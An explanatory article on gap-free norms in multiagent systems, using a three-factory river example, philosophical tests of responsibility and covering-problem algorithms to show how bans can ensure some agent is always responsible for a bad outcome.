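# Gap-free norms: designing rules so that some agent can always be held responsible for a bad outcome

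## What a gap-free rule is

A gap-free rule is a set of bans on actions under which at least one agent, such as a person, a company or an AI system, is responsible for every bad outcome. An agent is responsible if it broke one of the bans, or if it had a lawful option that would have prevented the harm and did not take it. The idea comes from multiagent systems, the part of computer science that studies independent decision-makers acting in the same environment, and it draws on game theory and moral philosophy.

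An ordinary safety rule guarantees that the harm cannot happen if everyone obeys. A gap-free rule gives a weaker guarantee, that if the harm happens even though everyone obeyed, at least one agent is responsible for it. A gap-free rule can usually work with fewer bans. The example that introduces the idea, about three factories and a river, comes from Shi and Naumov (2026), *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*.

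### Three factories and a river

Factories a, b and c stand on the same river. Each must dump its waste once in every three-day cycle. The river can absorb the waste of two factories in a day, but if all three dump on the same day, the fish die. The local government wants a law that deals with this.

Each factory is an agent, meaning anyone or anything that chooses an action. The actions here are dumping on day 1, day 2 or day 3. The factories choose at the same time, and their choices together form an action profile, which determines the outcome. Three factories with three days each give 27 profiles, and the fish die only in the 3 where all the factories dump on the same day. These are the prohibited outcomes, which the designer of the law wants to avoid. In the model, the other 24 are equally acceptable, and what the factories want is left out.

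A law (or norm, or rule) is a set of banned actions. Any action outside the set is lawful. Agents can break the law, so a ban on dumping does not physically stop a factory from dumping.

### Five laws, from six bans to none

The strictest law in the example, L0, has six bans, which allow factory a to dump only on day 3, b only on day 1, and c only on day 2. Only one profile is lawful, and the fish survive under it. If the fish die, two factories must have broken the law, because L0 lets only one factory dump on any day.

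That is stricter than it needs to be. Killing the fish takes all three factories, so it is enough to keep one of them away on each day. L1 does this by banning a from dumping on day 1, b on day 2, and c on day 3. Each factory now has two days to choose from, and the fish still survive if all three obey. If the fish die, exactly one factory broke the law, the one that was banned from dumping that day. L0 and L1 are both useful laws, meaning that no prohibited outcome can occur if everyone obeys. L1 needs all three bans, because lifting any one of them would allow all three factories to dump on the same day.

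L2 keeps the bans on a for day 1 and on b for day 2, but lifts the ban on c, which may now dump on any day. All three factories can then lawfully dump on day 3 and kill the fish. But c could have dumped on day 1, when a may not dump, or on day 2, when b may not. Either choice would have saved the fish, whatever a and b lawfully did. A safe action is a lawful action that prevents every prohibited outcome as long as the others obey the law, and an agent who has a safe action under the law is a principal agent. Factory c is responsible when the fish die on day 3 because it could have saved them without anyone's agreement.

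Shi and Naumov mention only c as a principal agent in their informal account of L2, but a and b also qualify under their formal definitions. Factory a can safely dump on day 2 because b is not allowed to dump that day, and factory b can safely dump on day 1 because a is not allowed to. So if all three dump on day 3, all three are responsible.

L3 bans only factory a from dumping on day 1. The fish can now die lawfully on day 2 or day 3. Factories b and c each have a safe action, which is to dump on day 1. Factory a has none, because it can lawfully dump only on day 2 or 3, and the other two may dump on either day. If the fish die on day 2 or 3, b and c are responsible and a is not. If they die on day 1, a has broken the law and is responsible for that. This result is slightly odd, since the only factory the law restricts is also the only one that is not responsible when the fish die lawfully.

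L4 bans nothing. Every profile is lawful, and no factory has a safe action, because whichever day it picks, the other two can pick the same one. If all three dump on day 2, nobody is responsible. One might object that any of the three could have saved the fish by picking another day, given what the other two actually did. That is true, but Shi and Naumov ask for an action that works whatever the others lawfully do, and L4 gives nobody such an action. (Philosophers disagree about which reading of "could have done otherwise" is the right one for responsibility.)

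| Law | Bans | Lawful profiles | Of these, fish die in | Responsible if all dump on day 1 | On day 2 | On day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | a on days 1 and 2; b on days 2 and 3; c on days 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | a, c | a, b | b, c |
| L1 | a on day 1; b on day 2; c on day 3 | 8 | 0 | a | b | c |
| L2 | a on day 1; b on day 2 | 12 | 1 | a | b | a, b, c |
| L3 | a on day 1 | 18 | 2 | a | b, c | b, c |
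| L4 | none | 27 | 3 | nobody | nobody | nobody |

### Legal and counterfactual responsibility

The table mixes two kinds of responsibility. An agent is legally responsible if it took a banned action and a prohibited outcome happened. An agent is counterfactually responsible if a prohibited outcome happened, nobody broke the law, and the agent had a safe action. The second definition doesn't need to add that the agent failed to use the safe action, because nobody can have used one if everyone obeyed the law and the prohibited outcome still happened.

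A law is gap-free if every prohibited outcome has at least one agent who is responsible in either way. A responsibility gap is a prohibited outcome for which no single agent is responsible. L0, L1, L2 and L3 are gap-free, but L4 is not.

Counterfactual responsibility applies only when nobody broke the law. If anyone did, only the lawbreakers count as responsible. To see why, suppose that under L3 factory a breaks the law and dumps on day 1, and b and c dump that day too. The fish would have survived if a had obeyed the law, and it would be strange to blame b and c for relying on a to do so.

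The condition can also excuse an agent who did not rely on anything of the kind. Suppose there is also a sluice keeper who can close a gate and protect the fish for the whole cycle, whatever the factories do, but who leaves it open. If all three factories then dump on day 2 under L3, the keeper is responsible along with b and c. If all three dump on day 1, factory a has broken the law, so a alone is responsible, even though closing the gate would still have protected the fish. Under these definitions, one agent's offence can remove another agent's responsibility for a failure that the other agent could have prevented.

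The extended version of the paper, Shi and Naumov (2025), contains a proof that a law is gap-free exactly when it is useful or some agent has a safe action under it. If a law is useful, every prohibited outcome includes a banned action, so whoever took that action is legally responsible. If a law is not useful, at least one prohibited outcome includes no banned action. An agent can then be responsible for that outcome only counterfactually, which requires having a safe action. One such agent is enough for the whole law, because a safe action would have prevented every lawful disaster.

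So every useful law is gap-free, but a gap-free law need not be useful, as L2 and L3 show. The proof also shows why a single ban is enough in the factory example. To make day 1 safe for b, the government only has to keep one other factory away that day, without restricting days 2 and 3.

Under these definitions, a law bans actions and cannot single out agents, which matters in practice. "Factory a dumps on day 1" and "factory b dumps on day 1" count as two different actions, so L3 can ban one and allow the other. Where two agents share the same action, a law must ban it for both or for neither. Shi and Naumov regard this as a form of fairness built into the model, but it can be a drawback. In their example, two players each choose heads or tails, and the outcomes in which their choices match are prohibited. The only useful law bans both heads and tails, which leaves neither player a lawful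 action. Treating one player's heads and the other player's heads as different actions solves the problem, because a law can then ban one player from heads and the other from tails. Traffic lights work this way, letting east-west traffic go while north-south traffic waits.

### Why a designer might settle for the weaker guarantee

If L1 keeps the fish alive with three bans, it is fair to ask why anyone would want L2 or L3.

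Shi and Naumov answer that a useful law forbids harmless plans that the agents could have arranged among themselves. Of the 24 profiles in which the fish survive, L0 allows 1, L1 allows 8, L2 allows 11, L3 allows 16, and L4 allows all 24. Suppose factory c has a large order to finish and wants to dump on day 3, and factory a is willing to promise that it will dump on day 2. L1 forbids this harmless plan because it bars c from dumping on day 3, whatever anyone has promised. L2 lets the two factories make the deal.

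A better-chosen useful law would not remove the problem, because production schedules change and the best plan for this cycle may be a bad one for the next. Laws ought to be stable, so a government should not rewrite its bans every few days to keep up. The factories can adjust an agreement between themselves much more easily.

L4 goes further and drops the law altogether, leaving the factories to rely on agreement. Agreements can fail because the factories have no way to communicate or their interests conflict. Agreement is harder still in systems that mix different sorts of agent, and Shi and Naumov mention roads shared by autonomous vehicles and human drivers, and a ranch with sheep, sheepdogs, herders and wolves. Under L4, if talks fail, no factory can be sure of saving the fish by itself, and nobody is responsible if they die. Under L3, b and c can still negotiate over any day, but each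 can also leave the talks and dump on day 1, knowing that the fish will live as long as factory a obeys the law. If neither does so and the fish die without anyone breaking the law, both are responsible.

This is a sensible argument for leaving room to negotiate, but it doesn't show that the fish will survive. L3 gives two factories a sure way to prevent the harm, and whether they use it presumably depends on what they would lose by being held responsible. Shi and Naumov leave incentives out of their model, so the definitions don't cover this.

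### Two meanings of "responsibility gap"

Writers on AI often use "responsibility gap" for a different problem. Naumov and Tao (2025) distinguish the two meanings in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*. In one, the gap arises because the actor lacks moral agency, as with small children, animals and, in many people's view, AI systems. In the other, it arises because the way a group makes its decisions leaves no single agent responsible for the result, even if every member is a competent adult.

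The usual reference for the problem with the actor is *The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004), an article about machines that learn. It starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. If a machine works as its manual describes, the operator controls it and is responsible for what happens. If it has a defect, the manufacturer is responsible. Neither rule covers a machine that changes its own rules of behaviour during use. One example is a Mars vehicle that stores video images of the ground it has crossed, along with how hard each stretch was to cross, and steers by that record. It drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to go there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was reasonable and correctly written, and that the fatal decision was based on experience the vehicle had gathered on Mars. Matthias concludes that for a growing class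 of machine actions "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility. He worries mainly about the humans around the machine, who would normally be held responsible for it but no longer fairly can be.

A gap-free law addresses the problem with the group. Under L4 there would be a gap even if the factories had excellent managers who knew exactly what they were doing. Naumov and Tao give the example of a simplified version of the procedure for launching American nuclear missiles. The President must authorise the launch, and then two officers must simultaneously turn keys that are too far apart for one person to turn both. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, because any of them could have stopped it. But if the country is under attack and the President decides against a retaliatory strike, on this account nobody is responsible for the absence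 of a strike. The President could not have guaranteed one, since either officer might have refused to turn the key, and neither officer could have guaranteed one.

An everyday case comes from Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*. Two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, each friend picks one, and they miss each other. Each is responsible for having gone where they went. Neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because neither had any choice that made missing the other less likely. (That is a test based on probabilities, where Shi and Naumov ask for a guarantee.)

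Solving one of these problems does not solve the other. If a learning system ran factory c, c would still be responsible under L3 for a lawful disaster on day 2, but Matthias's question of who can fairly answer for such a system would be just as hard.

### Where the idea comes from

The notion of a gap-free law joins two separate lines of work. One began with Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, who built on earlier work by Moses and Tennenholtz. They proposed "social laws", such as keeping to the right of the path, for a building full of mobile robots with many different programmers, so that the robots would not collide and would rarely need a central controller or negotiation. The term "useful law" is also theirs, but they used it differently, for a law under which each agent can reach its goals whatever the others lawfully do. Fitoussi and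 Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, then looked for useful laws with as few constraints as possible. The other line began in philosophy, where Philip Pettit suggested in 2001 that a committee can reach a decision for which none of its members is responsible. In 2011 Braham and van Hees named such cases responsibility voids, but doubted that they matter much in practice. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, agreed with them about the committee procedure at the centre of that debate, provided that members may vote untruthfully, but showed that other procedures produce voids even then. Shi and Naumov took the bans and the search for the fewest constraints from the work on robots, and the demand that there be no voids from the philosophers. Unlike Shoham and Tennenholtz, who wanted laws that would spare agents the need to negotiate, they deliberately leave agents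 something to negotiate about.

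## Choosing the test of responsibility

By Shi and Naumov's definitions, nobody is responsible when all three factories dump on the same day under L4, the law with no bans. That result depends on the definitions as well as the law, and a different definition can close the gap without any bans. If an agent is responsible whenever its action was a necessary part of what caused the harm, then all three factories are responsible, because it took all three to kill the fish.

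Whether a rule is gap-free depends on the test used to decide if an agent is responsible. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed several tests, which give different answers even in simple cases.

### The counterfactual test, step by step

Shi and Naumov's test for lawful disasters builds on a common excuse, "I couldn't help it". Harry Frankfurt gave the idea its standard wording in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). His "principle of alternate possibilities" (later writers usually say "alternative") is that someone is "morally responsible for what he has done only if he could have done otherwise".

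The principle is intuitive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), Kurt steals John's lunch. Blaming Kurt seems right until we learn that a bully forced him to do it. The same entry describes an argument from the philosopher David Widerker. Suppose Trent coughs loudly during a lecture because a bug flew into his mouth. If the speaker complains, he can ask what she would have had him do instead. Unless she has a good answer, it is unreasonable to blame him.

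Getting from this principle to a test that a designer can apply takes three more steps, and one could object to any of them.

The principle is about what a person has done, but a designer cares about outcomes. Three separate decisions killed the fish, and the sluice keeper left the gate open by not acting. So the test has to extend the principle to results that several agents produce together and to failures to act.

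The designer also has to define "could have done otherwise" for cases where the result depends on other people. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, follow other recent work in AI and take it to mean that the agent had a strategy that would have prevented the bad outcome no matter how the others acted. This is much more demanding than the everyday meaning, and it is why nobody is responsible under L4.

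The last step is to drop the "only" from Frankfurt's "only if". In his wording, every responsible person meets the condition, but someone who meets it might not be responsible. Under the test, anyone who had a sure way to prevent the outcome and didn't use it is responsible, whatever else preventing it would have caused. The sluice keeper may have left the gate open because closing it would have flooded a village. If the designer forgot to list the flood among the prohibited outcomes, the keeper is still responsible for the fish.

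Trent's question gives some support to the demand for a guarantee. Under L4, factory b can ask which day it should have picked, and nobody could have told it in advance, because the other two might have picked the same day. Under L3, which bans only factory a from dumping on day 1, the answer is that factory b should have dumped on day 1.

### Frankfurt's objection

Frankfurt stated the principle to attack it, and in the next paragraph he writes that it "is false". Jiang and Naumov mistakenly call it "Frankfurt's definition" of responsibility.

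In his counterexample, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to decide. If he sees that Jones is going to choose something else, he will make Jones perform the action by a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain. As it happens, Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black does not intervene. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as if Black had not been there.

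Frankfurt argues that Black's presence made the action unavoidable but played no part in why Jones did it. He proposes a narrower principle, that a person is not responsible for an action if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise. Jones had his own reasons, so the narrower principle does not excuse him.

One reply to Frankfurt's example, which the textbook chapter *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls the flicker of freedom, is that Jones still had a small alternative. Black needs some warning sign that Jones is about to decide the other way, and Jones could have given that sign or not. In a footnote, Frankfurt imagines that Jones's face always twitches before he chooses one of the options. But a twitch is a weak basis for responsibility, since nobody would count it as refusing to do what Black wants. Widerker and Robert Kane argued that the thought experiment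 has a basic flaw, and *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) offered a new example meant to survive their objections.

Others keep the principle only for ordinary circumstances, where there is nobody like Black. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some cases of this kind are fairly ordinary. Sally, for example, is learning to drive in a car with dual controls and steers to the right. Her instructor is happy with that, but would have forced the car to the right if she had tried to go anywhere else. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* takes a harder line, arguing that anyone who starts from the common-sense principle has no good reason to change their mind because of such stories.

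A designer of laws need not settle this dispute, because agents under a law, unlike Jones, usually have several alternative actions. But a similar problem arises with outcomes whenever another agent may bring about the same harm anyway.

### Two refusals and a yellow light

Jiang and Naumov take an example of this from Shi's *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023). In many American states, a prisoner on death row can ask for clemency, which both a state board and the governor must approve. Suppose both refuse at the same time, the state executes the prisoner, and DNA analysis later proves his innocence.

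Neither the board nor the governor is counterfactually responsible, because neither could have guaranteed the prisoner's life when the other might have refused. (In practice the board decides first, which changes who can guarantee what.) The result is even stranger if the governor votes to spare the prisoner and only the board refuses. The board's vote then decided the outcome, but the board is still not counterfactually responsible, because the governor might have refused.

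Trent's question now counts against requiring a guarantee. If the board asks what it should have done, we can answer that it should have supported the petition. That might not have saved the prisoner, but it was plainly the better choice for anyone who wanted to save him. The factories under L4 had no such better choice, yet a test that requires a guarantee treats the two cases alike.

Jiang and Naumov's other main example is a true story about Naumov's uncle. He was driving towards a junction when the light turned yellow, and he braked. A lorry hit him from behind and broke his neck. In the model, the lorry is too heavy to stop in time, so the vehicles collide if the uncle brakes, whatever the lorry driver does. They don't collide if the uncle drives on. The uncle is therefore counterfactually responsible for the collision, and the lorry driver is not.

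### Other tests

The simplest test is whether the agent broke a rule. It is easy to apply, but its results depend entirely on the rules, and an agent who obeys them is never responsible for anything.

A different test is whether the agent "saw to it" that the outcome happened, meaning that the agent's action guaranteed the outcome and that the outcome wasn't certain anyway. Without the second condition, everyone would be responsible for the fact that 1 + 1 = 2. The board and the governor each saw to it that the execution happened, because a refusal by either was enough to guarantee it.

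It is harder to define "seeing to" an outcome when agents act over several steps, and Shi finds fault with two existing definitions. Under the "strategic" definition, an agent sees to an outcome by following a plan that guarantees it. But a board might reject a petition before it reaches a governor who had also planned to refuse it. Nobody can observe the governor's plan, and blaming him for it would amount to blaming him for a thought. Under the "achievement" definition, the agent who sees to an outcome is the one who removes the last chance of a different one. A doctor might leave a dying patient untreated for six days and cure him on the seventh. The doctor removed the last chance of death, but deserves no praise for ensuring the cure, since the patient could have died at any point in those six days. Shi's own definition requires both that the agent removed the last chance of a different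 outcome and that the agent was able to guarantee the actual outcome at every point from the start.

Lawyers have a test of causation called NESS, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An action passes if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that was enough for the outcome and would not have been enough without it. This helps when either of two causes would have been enough alone. The prisoner would have died even if the board had not refused, because the governor refused too. A but-for test therefore clears the board, and by the same reasoning the governor. Under NESS both refusals count as causes, since each was sufficient by itself. NESS is also the test under which all three factories in L4 are responsible.

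Braham and van Hees start from NESS and add that the agent must have had a chance to avoid contributing to the outcome, which they measure with probabilities. The board passes easily, as it could have supported the petition and contributed nothing to the execution. The factories in L4 do not pass if every day is equally likely to be the fatal one, because no choice would have lowered their chance of helping to kill the fish. (They use their account to prove that only a dictatorship avoids both voids and the splitting of responsibility between different aspects of an outcome.)

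Duijf and Van De Putte use a best-effort test, under which an agent is responsible if it did less than it could to prevent the outcome. In one precise version, an action falls short if some other action would prevent the harm in all the same cases and at least one more. Refusing clemency falls short, because supporting the petition saves the prisoner whenever the governor agrees, and refusing never does. Dumping on day 2 under L4 does not fall short, because dumping on day 1 and dumping on day 2 each save the fish in some cases where the other would not.

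| Test | Board and governor both refuse | Uncle brakes and the lorry hits him | All factories dump on day 2 under L4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule (no bans in force) | nobody | nobody | nobody |
| Had a sure way to prevent it | nobody | uncle | nobody |
| Saw to it | board, governor | uncle | nobody |
| NESS | board, governor | uncle | a, b, c |
| NESS plus a chance to avoid contributing | board, governor | uncle | nobody (if all days are equally likely) |
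| Best effort | board, governor | uncle | nobody |

The counterfactual test looks worst in the execution example, where it and rule-breaking are the only tests in the table that leave nobody responsible. Most people would probably say that both the board and the governor are responsible, and four of the tests give that result. But the counterfactual test has an advantage for someone designing a rule, because it only holds an agent responsible if that agent could have stopped the harm alone. If a rule is gap-free in this sense, every lawful disaster could have been prevented by some agent acting alone. If the board is instead responsible because it made less than its best effort, there may have been nobody who could have saved the prisoner alone.

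In the yellow-light case, every test except rule-breaking gives the same result, making the uncle responsible and clearing the lorry driver. This may seem unfair to the uncle, probably because the story starts too late to include the lorry driver's chance, a minute earlier, to keep a longer distance. Philosophers who defend Frankfurt's principle also look back to earlier choices, which they call tracing. If Tom gets violently drunk and cannot stop himself from punching someone, he is still responsible because he could have chosen not to drink. Naumov and Tao build something like this into their definition, under which an agent is responsible if it could have guaranteed prevention at some point in the process. If the model began a minute earlier, the lorry driver could therefore be responsible as well. The designer's decision about when the process begins can matter as much as the choice of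 test.

The uncle braked because he was trying to obey the law. If the law really did ban him from driving on, then by Shi and Naumov's definitions he had no safe action, because only driving on would have prevented the crash. He broke no rule by braking, and the lorry driver could not have prevented the crash, so nobody would be responsible, a gap that does not exist without the ban.

*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) uses three tests together: active responsibility, passive responsibility and causal contribution. This works well for describing what each agent did, but a designer who wants a gap-free rule still has to decide which of the three are enough to fill a gap.

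### What the agent has to know

None of the tests so far depends on what the agent knew, which can matter a great deal. In an example from Naumov and Tao, Alice holds a short straw and a long straw so that Bob can't tell them apart, and Bob pulls one. Suppose he pulls the long straw. Once Alice had arranged the straws, pulling the other one was certain to give the other result, so Bob is responsible by the plain counterfactual test. But he had no way to know which straw was which, and it would be absurd to blame him.

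Naumov and Tao therefore require the agent to have known which strategy would work. Roughly, if an agent cannot tell two situations apart, the same action has to work in both. Each straw is short in one situation and long in the other, so neither choice works in both, and Bob is not responsible. Alice isn't either, because she could not control which straw he would pull. Adding the knowledge requirement therefore leaves no one responsible, a gap that would not appear under the plain test.

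That gap is worth accepting, because a safe action protects nothing unless the agent can recognise it as safe and use it. If a rule were gap-free only because agents like Bob count as responsible, the designer could truthfully say that someone is responsible for every disaster, even though nobody would have been in a position to prevent one.

The definition still holds agents responsible in at least some cases where they stay ignorant on purpose to avoid responsibility. Suppose Bob can measure the straws before he pulls one. Measuring first and then choosing is a strategy he knows will work, so he is responsible if he doesn't measure and pulls the wrong straw.

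Naumov and Tao also allow for agents who forget. A judge may tell a jury to ignore some evidence, for example, or a selection committee may have to disregard what it knows about a candidate. They argue that an agent can know how to reach an outcome even if it will not know what to do at some stage along the way, as long as every action at that stage leads somewhere from which it can still succeed.

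The factories are similarly ignorant, because they choose at the same time and cannot see each other's choices. A safe action still works, whatever the others lawfully do. But factory b can recognise day 1 as safe under L3 only if it knows that the law bans factory a from dumping that day. For a gap-free law to work as intended, agents therefore have to know the bans on others as well as on themselves.

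Some definitions of responsibility distinguish knowledge from intention. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023), for example, separates causal, informational and motivational responsibility. A court might care about all three, but for checking whether a rule has gaps, it is probably enough that the agent could have prevented the harm and knew how.

### Axioms that cannot all hold

In *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021) started with properties that a good test should have, known as axioms, and worked out which of them can hold together. Their tests give each decision a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, and a formula combines these scores into one for the outcome. Their main axioms are as follows.

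| Axiom | What it means |
|---|---|
| Knowledge symmetry | The same action gets the same score in situations that the agent cannot tell apart |
| Avoidance of contribution | An agent scores 0 for the one action that is certain to lead to a good outcome when every alternative is certain to lead to a bad one |
| Full contribution | An agent scores 1 for the one action that is certain to lead to a bad outcome when every alternative is certain to lead to a good one |
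| Complete control | An agent who alone steers events to a good outcome has no responsibility |
| No unavoidable responsibility | Every agent and every group has a strategy from the start that is sure to keep it free of responsibility |
| No responsibility voids | If nothing is left to chance and a good outcome was possible, some agent or group is responsible for every bad outcome |
| No individual voids | The same, but a single agent must be responsible |

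Each of these axioms sounds reasonable, but no test can satisfy all three. Suppose two autonomous vehicles are heading towards each other on a two-lane street, and neither can see what the other is doing. They avoid a crash only if each moves to its own right or each moves to its own left. If the first vehicle has moved left, the second is certain to avoid the crash by moving left, so by avoidance of contribution that move scores 0. If the first has moved right, the same move is certain to cause a crash, so by full contribution it scores 1. But the second vehicle cannot tell these situations apart, so by knowledge symmetry moving left must have the same score in both.

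The most important conflict here is between knowledge symmetry, no voids and no unavoidable responsibility, which Hiller and colleagues prove also cannot all hold together. In the vehicle example, left and right look exactly alike to each vehicle, so a test that treats them alike must blame a vehicle for both choices or for neither. If it blames a vehicle for both, that vehicle cannot avoid responsibility, and if it blames neither vehicle for either choice, nobody is responsible for the crash.

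They compare three ways of scoring a decision, each of which gives up something different. "Risk taking" measures how much worse an action could turn out than the best available response to the circumstances. "Negligence" is risk taking minus the risk the agent could not avoid. For example, a vehicle approaching a deer can swerve, which has a 30% chance of missing the deer, or drive straight on, which hits the deer only if it stays put. Swerving scores 0.7 for risk, because if the deer moves, swerving still has a 70% chance of a crash, while driving on has none. Driving on scores 0.3, because if the deer stays put, a crash is certain, while swerving would have reduced the chance to 70%. The vehicle cannot get its risk below 0.3, so driving on scores 0 for negligence and swerving scores 0.4.

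Risk scores leave no voids, but they make some responsibility unavoidable. The two vehicles on the street both score 1 whichever way they turn. Under negligence scores, an agent can always avoid responsibility, but this creates voids, and both vehicles score 0 even if they crash. The remaining method scores an action by how much it raises the guaranteed likelihood of a bad outcome. It avoids both problems but breaks knowledge symmetry, so an agent can get different scores for the same action in situations it could not tell apart, as in the mistake of blaming Bob for the straw.

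Hiller and colleagues think that giving up knowledge symmetry is usually unsatisfactory, which seems right. A designer who keeps it must choose a test that allows either voids or unavoidable blame. But changing the situation can prevent both. If the law bans one of the two vehicles from moving left, the other can avoid a crash by moving right, as long as the first obeys. If they crash even though neither broke the law, the second vehicle is responsible, but it could have avoided blame by moving right.

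Shi and Naumov's approach can be understood as a trade-off. If the law leaves an agent at least one lawful action, their test never makes that agent responsible without a way to avoid it. But the test leaves gaps in many situations that have no law, and the designer then has to remove those gaps with bans.

### Tests that are too easy to meet

Loosening the test to remove the gaps is a bad idea. If NESS is the whole test, every law is gap-free, including L4, and a designer has no reason to ban anything. This is because, when the agents' actions determine a bad outcome that was not inevitable, those actions together were enough to produce it. If we strike out actions one at a time for as long as the rest are still enough, at least one must remain, because otherwise the outcome would have happened whatever anyone did. Every remaining action is a necessary element of a sufficient set, so somebody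 is always responsible.

The law itself can also make responsibility uninformative. In Shi and Naumov's game of heads and tails, the only useful law bans both actions, so each player breaks it whatever happens. The law is gap-free, but finding a player responsible under it doesn't show what that player should have done.

A reasonable safeguard is to try the test on situations with no rule before using it on a proposed rule. If the test always finds someone responsible, even among factories that had no better day to choose, then its finding that a new rule is gap-free is uninformative. It also helps to ask Trent's question for every agent the test finds responsible. For factory b under L3, the answer is to dump on day 1, which b could have known before it chose.

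## Checking a rule for gaps and finding the least restrictive one

Once a designer has chosen a test of responsibility, checking a law for gaps is mechanical. Under Shi and Naumov's test, the check requires little more than a list of the prohibited outcomes. Finding the gap-free law with the fewest bans is easy for three factories on a river, but in general it is as hard as one of the best-known hard problems in computer science.

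### Checking a law

Write a1 for "factory a dumps on day 1", b3 for "factory b dumps on day 3", and so on. The check then has three steps:

1. List the prohibited outcomes, each as a set of actions. The factories have three: {a1, b1, c1}, {a2, b2, c2} and {a3, b3, c3}.
2. See whether each of these sets contains a banned action. If they all do, the law is useful and therefore gap-free, and there is nothing more to check.
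3. Otherwise, look for a safe action. Take one agent's lawful action and look at every prohibited outcome in which that agent takes it. If each of them also contains a banned action, the action is safe and the law is gap-free. If no lawful action of any agent passes, the law has a gap.

L3 bans only a1. The sets for days 2 and 3 contain no banned action, so L3 is not useful. In the third step, a2 fails because nothing in {a2, b2, c2} is banned, and a3 fails in the same way. But b1 is safe because the only prohibited outcome it appears in, {a1, b1, c1}, includes the banned action a1, so L3 is gap-free. Under L4, which bans nothing, all nine actions fail.

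The single safe action b1 is enough for the whole law, even though it concerns day 1 and the fish can die without anyone breaking the law only on day 2 or 3. Whenever that happens, b must have passed up b1.

Designers should repeat the check whenever they change a law, even if they only add bans, because a new ban can create a gap. Suppose a doctor has to prescribe drug X or drug Y, and a dentist, without knowing which, has to give the same patient painkiller P, Q or R. X is dangerous with P or Q, and Y is dangerous with R. A law that bans P and Q is gap-free, because the doctor can then prevent harm by prescribing X. If a regulator bans X as well, the only lawful choices left are Y for the doctor and R for the dentist. The patient comes to harm, and nobody is responsible because neither had another lawful choice.

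A useful law stays useful when more actions are banned, because every prohibited outcome already contains a banned action. But a gap-free law may depend on one particular action staying lawful, so making it stricter can open a gap.

### Bans as a covering problem

We can picture the check by drawing each action as a point and putting a loop around the points that make up each prohibited outcome. Each loop encloses a set of points, and the points and sets together are called a hypergraph. In an ordinary graph, every set has two points, joined by a line. A vertex cover is a choice of points that includes at least one from every set.

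A useful law is a vertex cover, because its bans include at least one action from every prohibited outcome. The factories' hypergraph has nine points in three separate sets of three. Any cover needs a point from each set, so a useful law needs at least three bans, which is how many L1 has.

To find out what would make a particular action safe, Shi and Naumov build a smaller hypergraph. They keep only the prohibited outcomes that include the action, then delete the action from each one because it has to stay lawful. What remains are the combinations of other agents' choices that would make the action harmful. The action is safe if the law bans at least one choice in each combination.

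For b1, the only set left is {a1, c1}, and a ban on either action covers it. Shi and Naumov prove that a law is gap-free exactly when it covers the full hypergraph or the smaller hypergraph for at least one action that the law leaves lawful.

If deleting the action leaves an empty set, no law can make that action safe. This happens in the game of heads and tails, which prohibits matching choices. If both players choose heads, the outcome contains no other action that a law could ban instead. The same is true of tails, so the law that bans both actions is the only gap-free law and the only useful one.

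### Minimal and minimum laws

A gap-free law is minimal if lifting any of its bans, alone or together with others, would open a gap. A minimum gap-free reduction of a law has the fewest bans of any gap-free law that a designer can reach by lifting bans from the original. A minimal law reached by lifting bans from the same original can have more bans than a minimum reduction.

The example of the doctor and the dentist shows the difference. Suppose the law first bans Y, P and Q, which leaves X for the doctor and R for the dentist. If the regulator lifts the ban on Y, the bans on P and Q remain, and X is a safe action. Lifting either of those two bans would make X dangerous again and leave no safe action, so this law is minimal, with two bans. But the regulator could have lifted the bans on P and Q instead. The remaining ban on Y makes R safe for the dentist, so one ban is enough.

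To reach a minimal law, a designer lifts bans one at a time for as long as the law still passes the check, and stops when no single ban can be lifted. This is enough because Shi and Naumov prove that whenever several bans can be lifted together, at least one of them can be lifted alone. Suppose lifting several bans leaves some action safe. If the original law banned that action, lifting that one ban is enough to make it safe. If the original law allowed it, lifting any one of the lifted bans alone leaves it safe.

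The minimum is harder to find, because the order in which the designer lifts bans can lead to a dead end, as it did for the regulator. Shi and Naumov's algorithm therefore checks every way a reduction could avoid gaps. The reduction could remain useful if the original law was, keep a lawful action safe, or lift the ban on an action and make that action safe. For each possibility, the algorithm finds the sets that the remaining bans must cover, then searches for a small cover using only bans from the original law. It keeps the smallest law it finds.

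Shi and Naumov defend starting from an existing law on the ground that laws should be stable, and lifting bans never takes away anything that agents were allowed to do. Starting from an existing law also avoids an absurd result. If the search began with a ban on all nine actions, it could end with a law that forbids factory a from dumping on any day. That law has only three bans, and no disaster is lawful under it, but only because factory a has to dump at some point and can't lawfully do so. L0 allows each factory to dump on at least one day, so every reduction of L0 does too.

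### The search from L0

L0 has six bans: a1, a2, b2, b3, c1 and c3. The table shows what the algorithm has to cover for each kind of reduction. The last column gives the result of a simple approximation method, explained below.

| How the reduction avoids gaps | Sets of bans to cover | Fewest bans needed | Bans kept by the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remains useful | {a1, c1}, {a2, b2}, {b3, c3} | 3 | 6 |
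| Keeps a3 safe | {b3, c3} | 1 | 2 |
| Keeps b1 safe | {a1, c1} | 1 | 2 |
| Keeps c2 safe | {a2, b2} | 1 | 2 |
| Lifts the ban on a1 and makes a1 safe | {c1} | 1 | 1 |

(Lifting any of the other five bans works like lifting the ban on a1.)

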